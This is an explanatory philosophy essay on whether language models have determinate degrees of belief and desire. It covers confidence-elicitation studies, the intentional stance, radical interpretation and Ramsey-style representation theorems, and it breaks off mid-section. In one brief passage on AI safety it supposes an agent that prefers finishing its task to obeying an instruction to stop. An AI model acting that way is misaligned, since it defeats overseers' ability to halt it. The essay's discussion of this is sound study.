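# Whether Large Language Models Have Determinate Degrees of Belief and Desire

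## What would it mean for a language model to have a degree of belief or desire?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers who study language models often attribute degrees of belief to them ("the model is 80% confident that the treaty dates from 1648") and degrees of preference ("the model values this outcome twice as much as that one"). Philosophers and decision theorists have worked out in some detail what such statements mean when applied to people. They disagree about whether language models have degrees of belief and preference at all, and whether any such degree would be a single number.

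Suppose a user asks a model whether a bridge opened before 1900, and how sure it is. The model says yes, with 80% confidence. In a new conversation, the user rephrases the question, and the model says yes with 65% confidence. The user then offers a bet in which the model wins ten dollars if the bridge opened before 1900 and loses ten if it did not. At either level of confidence, the bet has a positive expected payoff, but the model declines it. What is the model's credence, or degree of belief, that the bridge opened before 1900?

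The case is invented, but small models behave much like this. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five open models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual and mathematical questions and measured their confidence in three ways. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, then for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and then offered a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, two points off for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The three measures barely agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. This is partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical answers were 90 or higher, which leaves little ordering to correlate. That clustering doesn't so easily explain why the models still passed in 26.8%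 of those very confident cases, since passing has the higher expected score only if the model is less than two-thirds sure of its answer.

Larger models' answers change less when a prompt is reworded. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 100 queries with two wordings of the request for a confidence score, and the scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed fairly stable when the scale or single words of the prompt changed, though less so in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) discuss a case much like the bridge case, in which a model gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at two-to-one odds. They report that framing effects (changes in a response that come from wording alone) largely disappear in the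 strongest models they tested.

So the puzzle is milder for the best systems, but a high correlation does not remove it. If a model's stated confidence were exactly fifteen points lower under the second wording on every question, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would still give 80% and 65% for the bridge. Factors other than wording also affect stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which a chat model assigned higher confidence to its own answer than to the same answer attributed to the user.

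### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the process with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The software samples a token at random according to these probabilities and gets perhaps "David". It appends that token, runs the model on the longer sequence and gets "Fincher". Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers, and a user who asks for a confidence level receives one of several numbers the model could have produced. Settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probability distribution, change how likely each answer is.

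The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using the preceding tokens. These temporary lists are the model's activations. The weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use, determine how the network computes them.

Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that this stage rewards plausible continuations and does not directly reward truth. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the kinds of response that people prefer, and in fields such as mathematics and programming reward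 answers that a computer can check. Some developers also train models to attach probability estimates to their assertions. If a model says it is 80% confident in a claim about a bridge, that figure may therefore partly reflect training in how to express confidence, as well as what the network has learned about bridges.

The context is all the text the model has to work with at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and its own earlier output. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps become part of the context. An instance is one run of a model with its own context. Thousands of instances can run at once on the same weights with different contexts. Developers also build agents by adding software that lets a model use tools such as a web browser or a memory store, so that its output can start a search or make a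 purchase. An agent's choices provide a kind of evidence that its statements alone cannot.

A language model computes exact probabilities, but none of them is obviously a credence. Unlike a credence that Fincher directed the film, the probability that "Fincher" follows "David" is about a string of text rather than the film.

### Credence, utility and calibration

A proposition is what a sentence claims, whatever words express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the usual formal definition, the set of possible states of the world in which the claim is true. Two wordings of the bridge question pick out the same set, which is why answers of 80% and 65% seem to conflict. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the standard view, a rational agent's credences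 are probabilities, so a rational agent with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge opened before 1900 has a credence of 0.2 that it did not.

The parallel measure for desire is utility, a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome compared with others. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows a long tradition in defining desires as representations of a state to be achieved, as rankings of such states, or as assignments of utility to them. A ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, while utilities also show how far apart they are. The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventional, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a utility of 7 means nothing by itself, but it is meaningful to say that the gap between the first and second outcomes is twice the gap between the second and third.

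Decision theory joins the two measures. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each weighted by the credence in the state that would bring it:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here s ranges over the possible states, p(s) is the agent's credence in each state, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the bet on the bridge has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 at a credence of 0.8, and 3 at a credence of 0.65. Refusing the bet has an expected utility of 0, so an agent who maximises expected utility refuses only if its credence is below one half.

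That verdict depends on the utilities. If losing ten dollars has a utility of −50, the expected utility of betting at a credence of 0.8 is 8 − 10 = −2, so an agent that is 80% sure should refuse. A single choice reflects both belief and desire. Smolin and Wilder therefore decline to call a special reluctance to bet irrational, since risk aversion could explain it. For a chatbot, a more basic question is whether ten dollars is worth anything to it at all.

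Calibration, by contrast, is the fit between a model's stated probabilities and the world. A model is calibrated if 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for every other probability. This is a property of many statements taken together, so a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small models. After rescaling, verbal confidence was better calibrated than a measure based on agreement among ten sampled answers, but only about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence about what credence, if any, the model has in a particular claim.

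### Four possibilities

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, raises the difficulty for people. Suppose you say you are 80% sure of rain tomorrow. Why not 81%, or 75%? Perhaps you have an exact credence and cannot quite read it, in the way that a crude scale cannot give the exact mass of a marble. Or perhaps your credence is more like a cloud, with no sharp edge for a better instrument to find. For the model and its bridge there are four possibilities, which people often run together:

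1. The model has an exact credence that nobody has measured.
2. The model has a belief state that is itself a range.
3. No fact settles which of several exact states the model is in.
4. The model has no graded attitude to the claim at all.

If the model has an exact credence that hasn't been measured, it might be 0.72. One of the two answers would then be too high and the other too low, and the refusal would come from something else, such as training that discourages gambling. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a probability or a preference out of a model, and more careful elicitation could in principle get closer to the exact number.

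Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, argued that an agent's credence can be a range in the sense that the agent may use any of several probabilities in deciding. His opponents took this to mean that we do not know the agent's credence exactly. Lyon's example is an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. The credence that a random ball is black should be 0.3. For blue, the evidence allows anything from 0 to 0.7, and some philosophers hold that the proper state is that whole interval, which perfect self-knowledge would not narrow. If the model's state about the bridge is of this sort, a demand for one number forces it to pick one, and 80% and 65% could both come from the same interval. The refused bet would still need explaining, because every probability between 0.65 and 0.8 favours taking it.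 Either the interval extends below one half or the model's utilities explain the refusal.

The possibility that no fact settles the matter resembles a range, but a range is itself a fact about the model. If the model's credence were a range from 0.65 to 0.8, it would be wrong to describe it as 0.72. If no fact settles the matter, a credence of 0.65 with one set of utilities and a credence of 0.8 with another might fit everything relevant about the model equally well, and nothing would make either one right. Levi mentions a view like this in a footnote and sets it aside because it works just like an unmeasured exact credence in decision-making. But the view can't be set aside when the question is whether "the model is 80% sure" is true.

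An attitude is determinate when there is a fact about whether the system has it and how strong it is, even if no one knows that fact. By this definition, an exact credence that no one has measured is determinate, and so is a credence that is a range. Levi called the unmeasured number "imprecise" and the range "indeterminate", but most writers now call a range, or the set of probabilities behind it, an imprecise credence.

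A language model might also have no graded attitudes at all. List reports the objection that a model that gives inconsistent answers to different prompts seems to lack stable internal states that could be beliefs. Inconsistent answers do not establish this, because a belief is distinct from its elicitation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and people also contradict themselves. But evidence from inside the network does not establish that models have graded attitudes either. Researchers can train a small classifier on a model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones at better than chance. Keeling and Street reply that this shows only that the activations carry information about truth. The classifier would also succeed if it detected desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, and even a belief-like state need not pair a proposition with a quantity.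 Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

A model without credences might still believe outright that the bridge opened before 1900, as people believe many things without assigning them a number. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more radical idea, that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there may be no determinate fact about how the concept of belief applies to them. It is also unclear who the believer is. The user got 80% and 65% in separate conversations, and if beliefs belong to instances of the model, these may be the credences of two different believers and so not conflict.

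The same possibilities arise for desires. An agent that must either finish a report on time or recheck its figures might recheck in six runs out of ten. It may have exact utilities that sampling obscures. Its desires may instead be a set of utility functions, as Levi allows, some of which put punctuality first and others accuracy. Several exact assignments of utility may fit equally well, with none of them correct. Or the agent may make its choices without wanting either outcome to any degree.

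The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does describe a test for the range. An agent that is indifferent between two options regards them as equally good, so a small improvement to one should tip the choice, whereas an undecided agent may stay undecided after the improvement. In the example, the user could grant ten extra minutes for rechecking and see whether the agent now rechecks every time. If the system samples its answers, one run would prove little, so the experimenter would have to compare how often it rechecks with and without the extra time over many runs.

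### Why the answer matters

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say "the model is 80% confident," they generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for some useful number. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence. Some also warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, which makes sense as a warning only if the model has a real level of confidence that the imitation could misrepresent. If models have no credences, then statements that literally attribute credences to them are all untrue, however well the numbers predict errors.

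Whether the model reported its confidence honestly when it said 80% depends on which possibility is true. If its credence was exactly 0.65, it overstated its confidence. If its state was a range from 0.65 to 0.8, the report was more precise than the state but fell within the range. If no fact settles whether its credence was 0.65 or 0.8, no fact makes 80% a misreport, though 5% would still have been one. If the model has no graded attitude, it had nothing to report, and an auditor could ask only whether the number was calibrated. Deception raises the same problem, since to deceive is to mislead knowingly. Smolin and Wilder observe that MASK, a test of whether models lie, explicitly assumes that models have beliefs one can elicit and compare with what they say.

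Goldstein and Levinstein note that much discussion of AI safety assumes that AI systems will have goals and beliefs about how to reach them. The strength of their desires matters too. An agent that slightly prefers finishing its task to obeying an instruction to stop poses a different risk from one that would give up almost anything to finish, but the two differ in this way only if something determines how strongly each prefers one outcome to the other. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an influential account of harm on which a being's interests depend on whether its desires are satisfied. On that account, a system with no desires has no interests of this kind to damage, and a system whose desires have no determinate strength could be harmed, but there would be no fact about how badly.

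## How does the intentional stance decide what a system believes and wants?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has whatever beliefs and desires one must ascribe to it to predict its behaviour well on the assumption that it is rational. He called this method of prediction "the intentional stance". His view is the best-known form of interpretationism, which holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best rational interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. If interpretationism is right, a model is 80% sure about the bridge if that credence is part of the best account of what the model does, even if nobody has found the credence inside the model.

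### The three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained the intentional stance with the example of a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take the physical stance, using the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, and people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. The design stance is easier. The opponent ignores the machine's physical make-up, assumes it will work as designed, and follows the instructions in its program. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex even for that. The opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance by working out the most rational move, given the rules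 and goals of chess, and expecting the computer to make it.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

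Under the intentional stance, a system ought to believe the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly think the shop is open because he correctly believes that Jones is clever, meant no deceit, and told him it was open. People ought to want survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and whatever they believe will help them get these. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, these rules are enough to predict that it will go for the cheese.

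When such a prediction fails, the interpreter revises the interpretation. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate only as needed. When an acquaintance does something odd, he notes, we first suppose that the acquaintance didn't hear, doesn't know English, or cares about something we had overlooked, and only later doubt his rationality. The interpreter can therefore respond to a surprising act by attributing a new belief, a new desire or less rationality, and each choice affects the others. Dennett accepts this circularity, and for living things he grounds all three judgments in what the creature needs to survive, the regularities of its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

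None of these steps produces a numerical degree of belief or desire. The 1971 paper does allow for a weighted hierarchy of goals, so some desires can be stronger than others. But the stance's predictions are coarse. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen legal moves have some merit, and the intentional stance often narrows the choice to those without picking one. To make that prediction, the opponent needs to know that the computer would rather lose a knight than a rook, but may not need to know how strong that preference is.

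A belief's content can be as indefinite as its strength. Dennett grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is off. He then withdraws most of them, because nothing in the thermostat is specific to heat. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would reduce the number of other jobs the device could do without reorganisation, and so narrow what its states could be about. Dennett finds no point in this process at which real belief begins.

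### Real patterns

Critics often accuse Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs is useful but describes nothing real, and he gave them some reason to. The 1971 paper said that intentional systems, as he defined them, need not really have beliefs, as long as ascribing beliefs to them helps to explain and predict what they do. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes a 1987 passage in which he described an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we can hardly manage without talking about them. If that were his whole view, saying that a model is 80% sure of something could be useful but never true.

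In *True Believers*, however, Dennett had already insisted that although anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it would succeed is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They foresee the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they have missed something if they do not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and the Martians can see this only if they describe people as having beliefs and desires.

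Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, turned this thought into a test. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and some of the dots are then changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is much shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 positions, so the exceptions take about 90 bits. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until stating the rule saves nothing.

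The same test applies to behaviour. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns on or off at every step according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A pattern of about ten trillion cells could contain a general-purpose computer running a chess program. An observer could predict the pattern's whole future without error by applying the rule to every cell, but this would take an enormous calculation. If they recognised a chess player, they could instead work out White's best move in their head, and would be right most of the time. Ascribing beliefs and goals to the pattern compresses the data enormously, and anyone who looks for this compression can find it.

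The predictive success of these ascriptions is a good answer to the charge that they are arbitrary. Dennett contrasts them with the patterns of astrology, which no one has ever got rich by betting on. But predictive success will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks that a belief must be a particular thing inside the believer. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. His view is a form of representationalism, on which having a belief requires an internal state that represents its content and plays the right causal role. Dennett thought some version of Fodor's hypothesis might well be true of people, but denied that the pattern in behaviour depends on it, since very different processes can produce the same pattern. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists have good reason to take seriously even though they are not bits of matter. He declined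 to say whether this made him a realist or an instrumentalist.

### When two interpretations fit

The same data can contain more than one real pattern by Dennett's test. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but simplify her in different ways, so their predictions sometimes conflict. They may disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, and even about whether she will kill herself. Each expects some errors and treats them as noise. Dennett holds that if both predict well over the long run, and comparing their successes would not help either of them improve, then no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes.

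Dennett denies that a closer look at Ella just before the decisive moment would show who was right. He argues that the closer look would abandon the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and that advance warning of one error does not refute an interpretation that allowed for errors all along. He still rules out some interpretations. An interpreter who has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil has lost the argument.

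Donald Davidson, who also held that interpretation fixes what people believe, thought this sort of indeterminacy was harmless. He and Dennett both accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that two translations of a language can fit all the evidence with no fact to decide between them. Davidson compared the rival translations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett found the comparison misleading, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. For degrees of belief and desire, an interpreter can multiply all of a system's utilities by ten without changing any prediction, as Davidson's comparison suggests. But if the interpreter explains a refused bet by a lower credence rather than a stronger dislike of losing, predictions about other bets will change.

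Dennett's estimate of how often such ties occur seems to have shifted. In 1981 he held that there is no fact about exactly what people believe when they contradict or deceive themselves, but he considered the possibility of radically different interpretations of a whole person practically negligible. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, in which a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings that both make sense. By 1991 he called radical indeterminacy a genuine and stable possibility. On either account, two conflicting answers and one refused bet do not show that there is no fact about the model's credence, because many interpretations fit so little behaviour and most of them would fail as more behaviour was observed.

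### Beliefs and opinions

"How to Change Your Mind", a chapter in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), argues that the word "belief" covers two kinds of state. Dennett takes the distinction from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, but warns that his own summary distorts de Sousa's paper. Beliefs proper come in degrees and combine with desires to produce behaviour roughly as decision theory describes. Other animals have these beliefs too. People also have language, so they can accept or reject sentences. De Sousa calls accepting a sentence "assent" and compares it to betting that the sentence is true. Dennett calls the resulting state an opinion. Opinions are all-or-nothing, and only creatures with language have them.

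Dennett illustrates the difference between opinion and belief with a man shopping for a sailing boat. The broker finds the *Molly B*, which meets every requirement on the man's list, but the man still has to decide to buy it. After he signs, his desire for the boat may fade, yet he remains committed to the purchase unless he backs out of the deal. In the same way, someone's confidence in an opinion can fade without their giving it up. This is Dennett's answer to the objection that our considered opinions are the very things we hold with more or less confidence. A person's opinion can also change while the beliefs that guide her behaviour stay the same, as when a smoker follows the argument that cigarettes are harmful, sincerely accepts the conclusion, and lights another cigarette.

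On this account, people cannot find out their own degrees of belief by introspection. They have to wait and see what they decide, and an observant psychologist might predict it as well as they could. In conversation, people constantly have to state their beliefs and desires more precisely than they hold them. In *True Believers*, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer can name a number and may even feel bound by it, but he did not want exactly that many beans before he was asked. A researcher who asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100 is making the same kind of request as the waiter.

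The distinction therefore matters especially for a language model, because most of what anyone knows about it comes from its sentences. We can compare what a person says with what they do, but a chatbot often does nothing except produce text, and even its refusal to bet is text. If a model reports 80% confidence, the report is at best evidence of an opinion, a commitment to the sentence "this is 80% likely". The credence, if there is one, would have to show up in what the model does when something depends on the answer, so we might learn very little about its beliefs from even thousands of such reports.

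The gap between opinion and action may be smaller than Dennett thought. In *If you want my opinion*, Frankish (2007) disagrees with Dennett's view that opinions show themselves only in speech. He argues that opinions can play a central part in conscious reasoning and decision-making because of our attitudes towards them, which are usually not conscious. A person who is committed to a sentence, and to acting on it, may then act on it. If something similar is true of a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, its sentences would be better evidence about its actions than Dennett's account suggests. This needs testing, because a system could also write one thing and do another, as the smoker does.

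### Davidson, Lewis and Stalnaker

Dennett says little about how an interpreter should weigh one ascription against another. Davidson started with an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs. Knowing the beliefs would let the interpreter work out what the speaker's sentences mean, and knowing the meanings would let the interpreter work out the beliefs. Davidson's *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) concludes that a theory must supply both at once. To make this possible, Davidson relied on a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should try to find the speaker consistent, mostly right, and fond of what is good, by the interpreter's own standards.

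In Davidson's basic theory, attitudes are all-or-nothing, and so is the evidence for them, since a speaker either holds a sentence true or does not. But the 1974 paper already draws on decision theory, and Davidson later developed a version that starts with preferences about which sentences should be true and derives degrees of belief and desire from them.

David Lewis treated beliefs and desires as graded from the start. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the workings of his parts, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. He wants to know how the physical facts settle the mental ones, so far as anything does, rather than to offer a practical method. Each ascription gives the degree to which Karl believes or desires a proposition at a certain time, with an arbitrary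 zero and unit for the desire scale.

Lewis lists six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy, at least approximately. Two of them do most of the work on beliefs and desires:

- **Charity.** Karl should believe what we would have believed given his evidence and training, and should want what we would have wanted. This improves on a cruder charity that simply makes Karl agree with us, because it allows for mistakes that were reasonable in his position.
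- **Rationalization.** Of all the things Karl could have done at a given moment, the one he did should have the highest expected utility, according to the beliefs and desires ascribed to him.

The remaining principles mostly connect these attitudes to language. For instance, Karl should normally try to speak truthfully, and his words should follow rules that one can state in finitely many words.

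Under rationalization, either a low credence or a strong dislike of losing could explain the refused bet, and an interpreter can use charity to help choose between them. If everything the model has read puts the opening in 1880, the interpreter should hesitate to give it a credence of 0.3 and should look more closely at its utilities. Lewis's interpreter applies the two principles together, much as Dennett's adjusts beliefs and desires together, but Lewis's has to satisfy an explicit formula.

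Lewis also thought that Davidson put too much emphasis on language as a way of revealing beliefs. He preferred to start by fitting Karl's beliefs and desires to all of Karl's behaviour, including his speech, and to work out what Karl's words mean afterwards. This is close to Dennett's view that behaviour reveals belief more directly than sincere assertion does. The drawback is that an interpreter who follows Lewis has little besides text to start from when a system produces almost nothing else.

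Lewis accepts that two interpretations could be equally correct when no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly and different compromises are equally good. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. He refuses to believe that two interpretations that ascribe different beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he writes, the proof would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. Ella's interpreters both make mistakes, so her case looks like one of compromise, which Lewis allows. Lewis disagrees with Dennett mainly about perfectly rational agents, and real agents are not perfectly rational.

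Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), as quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), defines desiring that P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. Believing that P is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Neither attitude affects behaviour without the other. A man's walk to the fridge is consistent with his wanting milk and thinking there is some inside, but also with his wanting to avoid milk and thinking he is walking to the door.

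Stated like this, Stalnaker's attitudes have no degrees. But Dennett's chapter on opinions quotes an earlier paper in which Stalnaker describes a simple version and a more sophisticated one. In the simple version, desire divides possible courses of events into those to seek and those to avoid, and belief determines which possibilities are relevant. In the sophisticated version, desire orders or measures the possibilities by desirability, and belief ranks them by probability. In both, the object of belief is a proposition, not a sentence, so the model that answered 80% and 65% cannot have had two credences about the bridge at once. Either its belief changed between conversations, or it responded differently to the sentences, a difference Dennett would attribute to opinion.

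The blog post also reports an objection by the philosopher Graham Oddie. In his example, a demon puts a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach that he believes he can turn on. By Stalnaker's definition, the man wants the radios to be on. Yet he may see nothing good in this and get no satisfaction from it. Similarly, if a machine reliably brings about some outcome, that alone may not show that it wants the outcome, let alone how much.

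### Does the view find minds in too many places?

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block uses "liberalism" for the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. Dennett's theory seems open to this charge. Dennett himself raises the example of treating a lectern as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Doing so lets us accurately predict that the lectern will not move.

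Dennett answers that the ascription adds nothing, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a similar worry about Lewis, that in some cases any behaviour would trivially confirm charity and rationalization. The remedy in both cases is to make the interpretation predict something we did not use to construct it. The lectern fails this test, but the thermostat barely passes, and Dennett accepts the result. He thinks a thermostat and a person differ in degree, though very greatly. The ascription to the thermostat still amounts to little, since its "belief" is not even definitely about heat.

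A harder case is a machine that behaves exactly like an intelligent person. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defends the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of, say, an hour. Each time someone types a line, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one, and types the next line from it. The machine would pass as an intelligent conversationalist, but it only looks up strings, and Block concludes that the only intelligence on display is that of the programmers. Treating the machine as a rational agent would predict its replies very well, so by the standard of *True Believers* it would have beliefs.

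No one could build such a machine. Even for conversations of twenty lines, with a thousand sensible choices for each line, the list would contain 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Dennett argues that even a 10% increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, so a brain of limited size must rely on compact principles that generate new responses. In practice, rich and flexible behaviour is therefore strong evidence against a lookup table. But this does not refute Block, because the machine only has to be possible in principle to show that intelligence is different from intelligent behaviour.

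*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Dennett's treatment of the thermostat suggests one way to develop this. Block's machine has no contact with the world except through typed lines. It cannot see that it is raining and report it, so an interpreter has little basis for taking its sentences to be about rain. This reply is weaker if the machine also has cameras and arms and the table lists what to do with them, although the table would then have to be even larger.

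An interpretationist could also accept that the machine, if it existed, would have beliefs. Lewis could instead add a principle that uses facts about Karl's internal parts. He includes these among the facts he starts from, but none of his six principles makes much use of them. Adding such a principle would be a substantial change, because two systems that behave alike in every possible situation could then have different beliefs. Dennett concedes less in his reply about limited brains. He treats a system's internal workings as evidence of how it would behave in untested situations, but still holds that its behaviour determines what it believes.

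## How can choices fix the exact strength of beliefs and desires?

Lewis's principle of rationalization calls for credences and utilities that make an agent's acts come out best, but it includes no procedure for finding them. Frank Ramsey had described one in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Every choice reflects both credences and utilities, so an interpreter seems to need an agent's utilities to measure its credences, and its credences to measure its utilities. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls this the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire. Ramsey's solution was to find one proposition whose credence an interpreter can work out before knowing any utilities.

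### Ramsey's method

Suppose Ana is choosing a holiday. She likes a week in Rome best and a week at home least. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set Rome at 1 and home at 0. We want to know her credence that the bridge opened before 1900.

Ana can choose between two bets on a coin toss. In one, she goes to Rome if the coin lands heads and stays home if it lands tails. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. If she prefers Rome to home but doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, so her credence in heads is 0.5. This only works if the coin is what Ramsey called ethically neutral, meaning that Ana doesn't care how it lands apart from what she wins.

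We can then use the coin to build a scale for her desires. A toss between Rome and home has an expected utility of 0.5, so if she values a week in Paris exactly as much as this toss, Paris also has a utility of 0.5. A toss between Paris and Rome is worth 0.75, and each further round of tosses halves the gaps between the marks on the scale. After five rounds the marks are 1/32 apart, and we can place a week in Lisbon between 0.6875 and 0.71875. If Lisbon's exact utility is 0.7, more rounds bring us as close to 0.7 as we like. We can also use the coin to compare gaps anywhere on the scale. MacBride and Marion (2019) show in *Notes to Frank Ramsey* that if Ana is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C), so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D.

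Finally, we offer Ana Rome if the bridge opened before 1900 and home if it did not. Where p is the proposition that the bridge opened before 1900, the expected utility of this gamble is P(p) × 1 + (1 − P(p)) × 0, which is just P(p). If she values the gamble exactly as much as the week in Lisbon, her credence is 0.7. In general:

P(p) = (U(gamble) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst))

Elliott (2019) calls this the betting formula in *Betting against the Zen Monk*. The more strongly Ana believes p, the closer the gamble's value is to the prize's value.

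A simpler method would be to ask how much Ana would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if p is true. But 70 cents would show a credence of 0.7 only if each extra cent mattered equally to her. Ramsey avoids this assumption by measuring utility first. His method still assumes that Ana maximises expected utility, that her credences in p and its negation add up to 1, and that she does not care about the bridge for its own sake. If she owned the bridge and its age raised its price, winning would mean a week in Rome plus a more valuable bridge, and our figure of 1 for the prize would be wrong.

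### Three representation theorems

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. There are dozens of these theorems, and Elliott's *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021) mentions a 1981 review that covered 28. Three have shaped most of the discussion.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in the 1940s. Their agent ranks lotteries whose chances it already knows, and its ranking must satisfy four axioms:

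- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

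An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if it always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero and unit, so the only alternatives have the form a × u + b, where a > 0. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it provides a measure of desire but not of belief.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both degrees of belief and degrees of desire from an agent's choices. The agent ranks acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must obey the sure-thing principle, by which an agent choosing between two acts ignores any states in which they have the same consequence. Other axioms require that the agent rank consequences the same way in every state, that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent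 would rather bet on, and that the set of states can be divided ever more finely. Savage proved that an agent who meets these conditions ranks acts by expected utility, and that the ranking fixes a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

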